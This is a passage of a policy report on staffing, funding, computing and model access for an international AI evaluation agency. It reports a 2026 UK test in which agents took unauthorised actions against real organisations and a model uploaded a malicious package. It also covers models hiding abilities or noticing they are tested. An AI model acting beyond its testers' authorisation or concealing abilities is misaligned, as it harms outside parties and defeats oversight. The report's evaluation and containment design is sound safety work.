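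The other attractions would bring in people with different views. A security engineer who agreed with LeCun that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures might still want to test unreleased models, and a statistician might come for the chance to publish. Hiring from many countries could also widen the range of views, although people who studied in the same few departments may think alike regardless of nationality. Higher pay would let the agency also hire capable people who saw the work as just a good job.

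The agency could also limit how much anyone's outlook influences the results. Before each test, evaluators who disagreed about the danger could agree in writing on what score would count as serious and how they would check for mistakes. National institutes that repeated the test could do so without knowing the agency's result.

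## Training AI auditors and evaluators where no profession exists

Better pay and conditions will help an agency only if enough people can do the work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, teaches some of the skills AI auditors need. He thinks very few people can answer the technical questions an audit raises (Irwin, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, 2026).

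### How many evaluators there are

METR is probably the best-known independent evaluator. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as a project of another Californian non-profit, and it became a separate organisation in 2023. Its staff set models long tasks in software and research, and time skilled people doing the same tasks. They then work out how long a task can be before a model fails more than half the time. METR has relied mainly on donations, and its policy is not to charge developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

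Most of its peers are also small non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. They include Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who run them, and Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave.

Nobody keeps a register of evaluators, so the table gives only a rough estimate. The British range starts from the institute's count of its technical staff, and the American range starts from how many staff a $10 million budget can pay for. The European range assumes that between a sixth and a third of the AI Office's 125 staff work on evaluation. The other ranges are guesses that assume few of these groups have more than a few dozen technical staff. The table leaves out academics and the developers' own testers.

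| Employer | Estimated technical staff working on evaluation |
|---|---|
| METR | 40–80 |
| Apollo Research, Transluce and other private groups | 80–150 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 100–130 |
| US centre | 20–40 |
| EU AI Office | 20–40 |
| Other national institutes | 60–120 |
| Total | 320–560 |

Newcomers often arrive through fellowships. The largest, MATS, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months, and in 2025 it took roughly 100 people at a time, twice a year. If all the other programmes together train as many, about 400 people finish a fellowship each year. Suppose a fifth of them go into evaluation and half of those work outside the developers:

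new independent evaluators a year = 400 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 40

If the evaluators in the table stayed in their jobs for three years on average, about 150 would leave every year. Some would take evaluation jobs elsewhere, but fellowships would replace only a fraction of the rest. Most recruits would have to come from other occupations and learn the work on the job.

### The new demand

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that from 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls. The audit mainly checks a company against its own published safety framework, so a company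 with weak commitments could pass easily.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, covers developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but nobody has yet agreed on equivalent standards for frontier AI.

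California's AB 1405, signed in September, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether companies' internal controls comply with the state's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Applicants must supply their operating procedures, any certifications they hold and a service description of up to 500 words. They do not have to pass an exam, and they must follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The register will carry a notice that California does not endorse the auditors on it.

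Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, an outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether six companies' safety controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method.

A Massachusetts bill would demand far more, requiring a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of each developer's catastrophic risks roughly every four months, according to Irwin. The next table estimates how many people all this would take, assuming that eight developers come under the state laws and that each of the six signatories of the accord takes in as many evaluators as METR is now placing at one developer.

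| Work | Assumed effort | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audits | 8 developers, 6 people for 3 months each | 12 |
| Risk evaluations in Massachusetts | 8 developers, 3 a year, 10 people for 2 months each | 40 |
| Evaluators placed inside companies | 6 developers, 6 people each | 36 |
| An international agency's core team | | 100 |
| Total | | 188 |

The total is between a third and three-fifths of the present supply, and nearly all of those people already have jobs. The Illinois audits account for very little of the total, and lawyers and ordinary auditors could do much of the work on them. The shortage would become serious if Massachusetts passed its bill, or if governments founded an international agency that had to recruit from the same few hundred people.

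### What a profession consists of

A profession has a shared body of method, so two competent members will do the same job in much the same way. A written standard lets outsiders judge whether the job was done well. Newcomers practise under supervision and pass an examination before they work alone. People who relied on careless work can sue the member who did it, and a member who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

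AI evaluation has the beginnings of a shared method, mostly in published tests and common software. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, including enough access, enough resources and freedom to interpret the results. The non-profit AVERI is designing audit standards. Fellowships offer some supervised practice, but no law requires it and no recognised examination exists. From 2029 California will be able to remove auditors from its register for misconduct, after giving them a chance to correct or contest the problem. Nobody has tested in court what an evaluator owes someone harmed by a model the evaluator passed.

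### How long it took in accounting

American accountants needed more than a century to put all these elements in place.

| Step | Year | Years after the first licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| New York licenses public accountants and holds an examination | 1896 | 0 |
| The Federal Reserve publishes a national guide to audit procedure | 1917 | 21 |
| Congress requires independent audits of companies selling new securities to the public | 1933 | 37 |
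| The profession adopts general auditing standards | 1948 | 52 |
| Every state uses the same examination | 1952 | 56 |
| A national board starts inspecting audit firms | 2003 | 107 |

In 1896, New York let experienced accountants apply for a licence without sitting the examination, which gave the state a supply of qualified people from the start. By the time Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, every state had a licensing law.

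Congress could have given the audits to government staff. At a Senate hearing on the bill, Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of accountants, argued for private auditors. Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." The senators accepted private auditors, but the act let investors sue auditors who certified seriously misleading accounts.

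Five years later, a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, showed that relying on auditors' conscience was not enough. The company had reported assets of about $87 million, of which roughly $19 million did not exist. Its president had invented inventory in warehouses and debts owed by customers. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had followed the normal practice of the time, which did not require them to inspect inventory or confirm the debts with customers. In 1939, within a year of the fraud's discovery, the accountants' national institute made both checks standard. In 1941, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the securities laws, began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The profession approved a written set of these standards in 1948.

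Outside inspection of auditors began only after another scandal. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, and by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. Inspection has not made audits reliable. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed, although it chooses many of them because they are riskier.

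Accountants had licences, examinations and decades of practice before federal law made audits compulsory, but Illinois will require AI audits before anyone has agreed how to do them. The early audits will probably vary a lot in quality. Much of the delay in accounting, though, came from waiting for a scandal or for political agreement, and the practical steps were often quick. New York held its first examination in the year it passed its law, and the institute changed audit procedure within months of learning what had gone wrong. An agency could set up a course and an examination in two or three years without waiting for states to agree on liability.

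### A training route

An agency could recruit trainees who are already good at one relevant thing, such as software engineering, computer security, biology or running experiments on people. All of them would need to program well enough to run an evaluation and read its logs. A practical test like the UK institute's would show whether they could.

A common course might last three months, half as long as the IAEA's course for new inspectors. Trainees would learn how models work and how to design a test, contain a model and write up uncertain results. They would practise on Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Instructors could give them evaluations with deliberate faults, such as a broken tool or an answer key the model can find, and ask them to explain why the scores are wrong.

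Statistics would take up a good part of the course. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a cyberattack. A beginner may conclude that it cannot do the attack, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The evaluator would miss the ability about one time in eight. With 50 attempts, that probability falls to about 0.5% if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since one badly written instruction can spoil all 50. Trainees need to learn the formula and how to recognize when the attempts aren't independent enough to use it.

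For the next nine months, trainees would work on real evaluations under a supervisor. They could begin by repeating a finished evaluation without knowing its result, then do part of a new one, and finally lead a small evaluation while the supervisor checked each decision. Each trainee would keep a record of the work, including mistakes.

Trainees would spend the last six months on a specialism. In cybersecurity, they would build isolated networks and learn to tell whether a model had exploited the intended flaw or got around the test. In biology, they would design studies that compare what beginners can do with and without a model's help, and learn to handle dangerous information. In model behaviour, they would look for deception and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

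Auditors would need their own branch of training, with more practice in interviewing staff, sampling records and checking evidence. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recommend that audits also examine the incentives inside AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A malware specialist may not know how to examine those incentives.

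For the final examination, the agency could give each candidate several unfamiliar models and two weeks to test them. As in the UK institute's auditing games, some of the models would have a hidden ability. Candidates would have to find the hidden abilities without reporting any that did not exist, and say how confident they were. They would also review a flawed evaluation report. The certificate would belong to the person and cover one specialism, whereas California's register is open to companies and does not require each employee to qualify.

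The number of supervisors would limit how many people the agency could train. If 15 experienced evaluators each took two trainees for the full 18 months, they would produce about 20 qualified people a year. A programme that started in early 2027 would have its first graduates in the second half of 2028, after the first Illinois audits began to fall due. Until then the agency would have to borrow evaluators and, as New York did in 1896, admit some experienced people without the examination. Irwin reports that Sara Jacobs, a US congresswoman working on a federal audit bill, also plans a transition in which government would do some of the work until there are enough private auditors.

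### Learning through joint tests

National institutes already train one another to some extent by testing models together. Their international network has published three joint exercises. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore and Britain led the testing and analysis. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. The final report credits them as co-authors.

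Adan and colleagues examined what each of the network's ten members did in these exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published record does not show it running a model. In at least one exercise, the EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed. The published record may omit some work, but it suggests that a country can take part several times without learning to carry out an evaluation from start to finish.

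An agency could organise the exercises so that every institute learns from them. It could rotate which institute leads, give each team its own access to the model, and have each team run at least one test it designed. Less experienced teams would slow the exercises and make more errors, so the agency should keep them separate from urgent pre-release tests.

### Can anyone certify methods that keep changing?

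AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An examination written in 2027 could reward skills that are obsolete by 2029. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to AB 1405, calling its register premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber's representative warned that the register would "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks audits work best against a defined standard, but she told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards a fuller system.

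Much of what a good evaluator knows goes out of date slowly, such as how to calculate the probability of 20 failures in a row, keep logs, question a surprising score and report what a test did not cover. The agency could certify these skills for the long term and make evaluators renew a certificate in their specialism every two years, with a short practical test on current models. Airline pilots similarly keep their licence but need a separate rating for each type of large aircraft, as well as regular checks.

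This answers only part of the objection. A certificate can show that someone is competent in current methods, but not that those methods will detect new dangers. The McKesson auditors were licensed and followed accepted practice. The agency should therefore not require everyone who tests models to hold its certificate, because outsiders with unusual methods may find what certified evaluators miss.

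### Will auditors be lenient with the companies that pay them?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". According to Jefferson Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

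The new laws deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. The Illinois bill forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and California bars auditors from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. California's legislature dropped a rule from an earlier draft that would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards. Neither law stops a company from choosing a more agreeable auditor next time.

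Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic supports the idea. The best evidence for it comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes together, the result does not show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also much easier than repeating an AI evaluation.

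As another safeguard, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged developers in a September letter to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let the evaluators decide what to publish. A lenient evaluator would then risk embarrassment if another group found a problem it had let pass.

An international agency funded by its member states would not depend directly on developers' fees, and it could assign private evaluators at random when it needed outside help. But random assignment requires several qualified evaluators to choose from. If only six groups could test a model for biological risks, and four of them had recently employed or advised the developer's staff, the agency could choose between only two.

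## The compute and secure facilities an evaluator needs

Trained evaluators would also need computing power and a secure facility in which to use it. Running a set of tests on a developer's model can cost a few thousand dollars, while training a comparable model can cost more than $100 million.

### Four uses of compute

| Use | What the agency pays for | Rough cost in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model that the developer runs | Tokens | From about $4,000 for a set of short tasks to $1 million or more for week-long ones |
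| Running weights on the agency's own chips | A few servers, all year | $140,000 to $1.1 million a year |
| Studying or retraining a model | Dozens of chips or more, for days or weeks | $20,000 to $4 million a project |
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of chips for months | $100 million to several hundred million, for the final run alone |

Short tests are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests that the UK institute ran with Irregular, a security testing firm. The institute let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, but the average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500.

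An evaluator needs chips to run a model's weights. At $2 per chip-hour, the illustrative price used earlier for ECMWF's training run, an eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year and eight servers cost about $1.1 million. The largest open models may need more than one server, and running extra copies of a model lets evaluators make more attempts at once.

Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards might take 64 chips for a week, or about $21,500. Training a new model from scratch costs more, but perhaps less than it used to. Magic, a company that develops coding models, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro for about $500,000 and surpassed it for about $4 million. These are the company's own figures, for single training runs. If they are roughly right, an agency could afford to train fairly strong models with hidden abilities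 for its own examinations.

An evaluator does not need to train its own models, so it avoids the cost of developing them. Magic estimates that matching its $4 million model with DeepSeek's methods would cost more than $100 million. A developer using 50,000 chips for three months would spend about $216 million at $2 per chip-hour, plus the cost of failed experiments and salaries.

### What a larger token budget reveals

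Evaluators usually limit the test-time compute a model can use, partly to control costs. In 2026 the UK institute measured how much these limits lead evaluators to underestimate a model's abilities.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models tasks from five public benchmarks, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part. Each model could submit up to 999 answers. They ran every task ten times with each model, and in five of those attempts they told the model whether each answer was right.

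| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

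The mathematics result is rough because it comes from only twelve problems. The gains in software engineering are small partly because the existing limits were already generous. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed much more.

Models also gained more from retrying when they were told whether their answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic in a hacking test, since a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but less realistic in biology, where an experiment may take weeks.

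The way evaluators divide the tokens also affects the results. On HealthBench, ten short attempts succeeded far more often than one long attempt with the same total budget. On FrontierMath the difference was small, and three of the newer models did worse when the researchers split the budget. An agency would therefore have to try both one long attempt and several short ones.

Very large token budgets improved models' results most on hacking tests. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's cyber suite only after using 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. An evaluator with a 10-million-token limit would have concluded that those tasks were beyond the models. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below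 30 million tokens.

The institute also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon on these hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Progress also looked faster at the larger limit, with the best models' horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The choice of limit could therefore change a government's conclusions about how soon to act.

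Longer tasks need larger budgets. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, the institute compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. The results roughly fit a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1

Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. AISI sums this up as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The figure for a week looks high, because if an hour's work takes 5 million tokens and b is at most 1, a 40-hour week takes no more than 200 million. But the formula describes the successful attempt that uses the fewest tokens, and an evaluator has to allow for less efficient attempts. Individual tasks also vary a good deal around the trend.

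Testing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, however large the token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving as the budget grew, but at large budgets each doubling brought no more improvement than the one before, and sometimes less. If each doubling adds four percentage points, gaining four points by going from 50 million to 100 million tokens takes 50 million more tokens, and gaining the next four takes another 100 million.

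The agency could choose a limit based on what an attacker would pay. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. An attack that costs $10 a try and works one time in twenty costs $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

### The bill for week-long tasks

Suppose the agency wants to know whether a new model can do jobs that take a person a week. It writes 50 tasks and allows ten attempts at each, with a billion tokens per attempt:

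50 × 10 × 1 billion = 500 billion tokens

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens the model reads (input) and $20 per million tokens it writes (output). The test would therefore cost between $2 million and $10 million. This estimate assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget, that the agency pays list prices, and that it tests one model in one configuration. It excludes staff and the computers on which the model carries out its tasks. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $10 for input and $50 for output, the range would be $5 million to $25 million.

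The actual cost should be near or below the bottom of these ranges because agents read far more than they write. At each step, the software normally sends the model the whole history of the task. If a task has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. Developers can store their processing of the earlier text and charge less when the model reads it again. For Opus 5.5, this "cached" input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price.

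The next table assumes that 95% of the tokens are cached input, 3% are new input and 2% are output. It includes the extra charge for storing new input, and the last column also assumes that the agency can stop after two-thirds of the planned attempts.

| Model | No discounts | With caching | With caching and a third fewer attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.2 million | $370,000 | $250,000 |
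| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4.3 million | $650,000 | $430,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.4 million | $1.2 million | $780,000 |

Stopping an evaluation early is likely to save less than caching, which saves about 80% or more in each case. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a free tool from the UK institute that recalculates the likely range of a model's success rate as results come in. The tool ends the evaluation when the range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trials, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57 to 97% and barely changed the scores. A 57% saving would reduce the original cost of $2–10 million to $0.9–4.3 million.

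But Pilditch planned about 2,000 attempts per trial, mostly on short questions. The tool saved 59 to 84% of them on pass-or-fail tests, which still left roughly 320 to 820 attempts. The agency in this example plans only 500. With luck the tool might save a third of those, but it might save none. AISI's *Optimal stopping* also warns that evaluations with fewer planned attempts may save less. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tool is designed to require more evidence, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

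Another method stops individual attempts that seem likely to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains a program to predict from an agent's behaviour whether it will succeed. On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced token use while preserving the agents' success rates and rankings. An agency could use it for routine comparisons, but it would be risky when testing for dangerous abilities, because a predictor trained on older models might stop a new one shortly before it succeeded.

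Actual bills for long tasks are close to the discounted estimates. *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. At those prices, 500 attempts would cost between $126,000 and $1.3 million.

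The agency should not assume that testing will get cheaper with each new model. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Time could be a tighter limit than money. If the agency had a model for only 30 days before release, it could not run two 19-day attempts one after the other. It would have to run hundreds at once, each on its own isolated computer, and the developer would have to set aside enough chips.

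### Buying, renting and borrowing

An agency that owned its chips would have the most control, because no supplier could watch its tests or cut them short. But buying a computer can take years, as ECMWF found, and the agency might need an American export licence for the best chips. It would also need to use the chips enough to justify buying them. If a chip cost $40,000 to own for four years, including electricity and maintenance, the agency would have to use it more than 57% of the time for owning to be cheaper than renting at $2 an hour. It might use its chips less than that if most of its work came in a rush before each major release.

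Cloud contracts would solve that problem, since the agency could rent more chips for a few weeks. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, all develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. A provider could see when the agency was unusually busy, and the provider's home government could order it to suspend the service. Contracts with two providers based in different countries would reduce the danger.

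A host government could give the agency priority on a national supercomputer, as Britain does for its institute. But the government would gain some influence over the agency, and it might provide less computing time when the agency was testing a model from one of the host country's companies. These machines also serve many universities, so they are a poor place to run a model that can hack unless their operators can completely isolate part of the system.

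Relying on credits from developers would do the most harm to the agency's independence, because a developer could see how the agency spent them and cut them off after a bad report. States could avoid this by requiring developers to supply an amount of tokens, fixed in advance, for compulsory tests. A $1 million test would add only 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run.

The agency will probably need a mixture of arrangements, such as owning a small cluster for its most dangerous work, renting chips for everything else and leaving most unreleased models on the developers' machines.

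### Keeping the model inside the test

An evaluation of an AI agent has three main parts: the model, a "sandbox" (an isolated computer on which the model's commands run), and software that passes messages between them. If the developer hosts the model, the messaging software needs a connection to the developer, but the sandbox does not need internet access. If the agency holds the weights, it can run all three parts without any outside connection.

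The UK institute left its sandbox connected to the internet during a hacking test in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute wanted agents to be able to download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but it did not tell them how they were allowed to use the internet.

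The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in ten of 122 attempts, agents acted against real people or organisations, taking 19 unauthorised actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that the agents' attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real harm. A second tester reported similar incidents, and some of the models' attempts to break into outside systems succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

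In the Claude breaches described earlier, a testing partner had left internet access on by accident. The British institute left it on deliberately, for a sensible reason, and still lost control of what its agents did. If unauthorised actions occurred at the same rate in the worked example, about 41 of the 500 attempts would include them.

It is safer to give agents copies of the software and documents they are likely to need, stored inside the isolated network, than to let them reach a short list of real websites, because a model can misuse an approved site. The list for a hacking test might well include PyPI, where one of the Claude models uploaded its malicious package. Full isolation does make tests somewhat less realistic. A model may fail because a tool is missing, so evaluators would have to check failed attempts and add whatever was missing.

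Weights need protection from thieves as well as from the model itself. An agency holding the weights of several unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. One useful safeguard is to limit how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which someone could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection in a little over two hours. If the agency limited outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, copying would take about three years, yet evaluators could still send out more than a thousand words of results every second. The agency would also need to encrypt the weights, ban personal devices from the room and require two people to approve any copy, because a thief with access to the machines could otherwise walk out with a disk.

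Someone also has to watch the tests. The institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but its security team did not notice the unusual data transfers until Tuesday, three days after the activity began on Saturday 25 July. The weekend may not explain the delay, but attempts that run for days need monitoring at night and at weekends, preferably with an automatic cut-off for unexpected traffic. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes five or six staff, so a pair would take about eleven. Some of them should be able to run the chips, and others should know how attackers work. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to stop a test without asking the scientists who designed it.

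## Getting access to models the agency does not own

An agency with good staff, enough chips and a secure building still could not test an unreleased model unless the developer gave it access. Developers can give outsiders different levels of access, and the level determines which questions the outsiders can answer.

### Eight levels of access

Suppose the agency wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's computer network. The lowest level of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. It lets evaluators test what an ordinary user could get the model to do. The developer risks little apart from bad publicity, but this access begins only once the model is on sale. None of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined documents access to a model before its release, so the projects' findings came too late to affect release decisions.

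Early access to the same interface lets evaluators assess whether the model is safe to release while the developer can still change it. The developer risks a leak or a delayed launch. The developer may keep changing the model after the test, so the agency would want a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do. If the fingerprint at release matches the one taken during the test, customers are getting the model that the evaluators tested. The agency would have to trust the developer to compute the fingerprints honestly or send someone to watch.

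Testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting around them. With the safeguards on, a model might refuse 95 of 100 hacking tasks and complete three of the other five. The evaluators would record a 3% success rate, although the model succeeded at 60% of the tasks it attempted. With the safeguards off, they could see how it did on all 100. But by sharing this version, the developer risks giving a dangerous tool to outsiders who may lose control of it, as the UK institute did in July.

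Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary, partly because a rival could train its own model on the full record. That record can help explain why an attack on the simulated hospital failed. The model may have lacked a tool, or it may have written that the hospital looked fake and then stopped trying. However, the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

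Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new examples. Evaluators could train the model on a few hundred solved hacking problems and see whether its scores jump. A large jump after so little training suggests that the model already had most of the skill and that earlier tests had failed to bring it out, perhaps because the model was hiding it. Fine-tuning also shows how little training someone with the weights would need to remove the safeguards. The developer can do the training on its own machines, but doing so could create a more dangerous copy of the model, which the developer must then guard or delete.

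Evaluators can look inside the model by recording its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They might record activations during obvious tests and ordinary conversations, then train a simple detector to tell the two apart. If the detector classified the hospital exercise as a test, the model might be treating it as one and might behave differently in a real hospital. Such detectors make mistakes and can respond to an accidental difference between the tests and the conversations, such as text length. By allowing this access, the developer risks revealing details of the model's design that would help a rival imitate it.

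If the agency had the weights, it could do all of this on its own chips. The developer could not watch the tests or cut them short, and the agency could return to the model years later to check an old result. The developer would risk the theft of its most valuable property, so it would want strict security at the agency's site.

Training logs and staff interviews mostly provide information about the company. They can show whether training accidentally rewarded the model for breaking into systems, or whether the developer left a worrying internal test out of its report. An interview costs far less than a secure cluster, but some developers might resist it more. Logs contain trade secrets, and an employee's candid answer could end up in a lawsuit.

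According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations mentioned earlier, requires at least open-ended use of the model and ideally access to its internal workings. Under the standard, evaluators should also have enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results. For most tests before release, it would be enough for an agency to use an early version without safeguards, read complete reasoning records and have the option to fine-tune the model, all on the developer's machines. The agency could ask for activations or weights when its results conflicted, and for logs and interviews after an incident.

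### Evaluators inside the company

A developer's own safety researchers already have most of these kinds of access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" too, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators even if its rivals did not. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

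The clearest step since then is METR's placement of about six people at one developer. Both companies also signed the White House accord on outside auditors later in September.

Embedded evaluators can learn things that remote testers would miss. They can hear that a test went badly before anyone writes it up, and ask the engineer who ran it what happened. But they work every day beside the people they are judging, in a building the company controls. The pledges would be worth more if the companies let someone else choose the evaluators, allowed them to publish, and agreed not to remove a team without giving notice and a reason.

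An international agency could place its own staff in these teams. Staff who moved from one developer to another could compare practices, but they would take each company's secrets with them. Separate teams that shared only their test results and methods would be easier for developers to accept.

### How Britain lost and regained early access

Voluntary access can end with little explanation, as the UK institute found in 2026. Official statements confirm that it did not receive one Anthropic model in September and that it was testing at least one new Google model in October. Many of the other details come from press reports, several of them based on anonymous sources.

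The British government has never said much about these arrangements. In January, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, declined to tell Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their newest models before release, saying the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models early.

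On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its testing before release. Some reports say Anthropic stopped a British review of the model, but de Zoete's letter suggests the review never began.

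Later that month, Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An anonymous senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Bloomberg also reported the policy and said Anthropic had not told the institute why it was withholding Mythos 5.1, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

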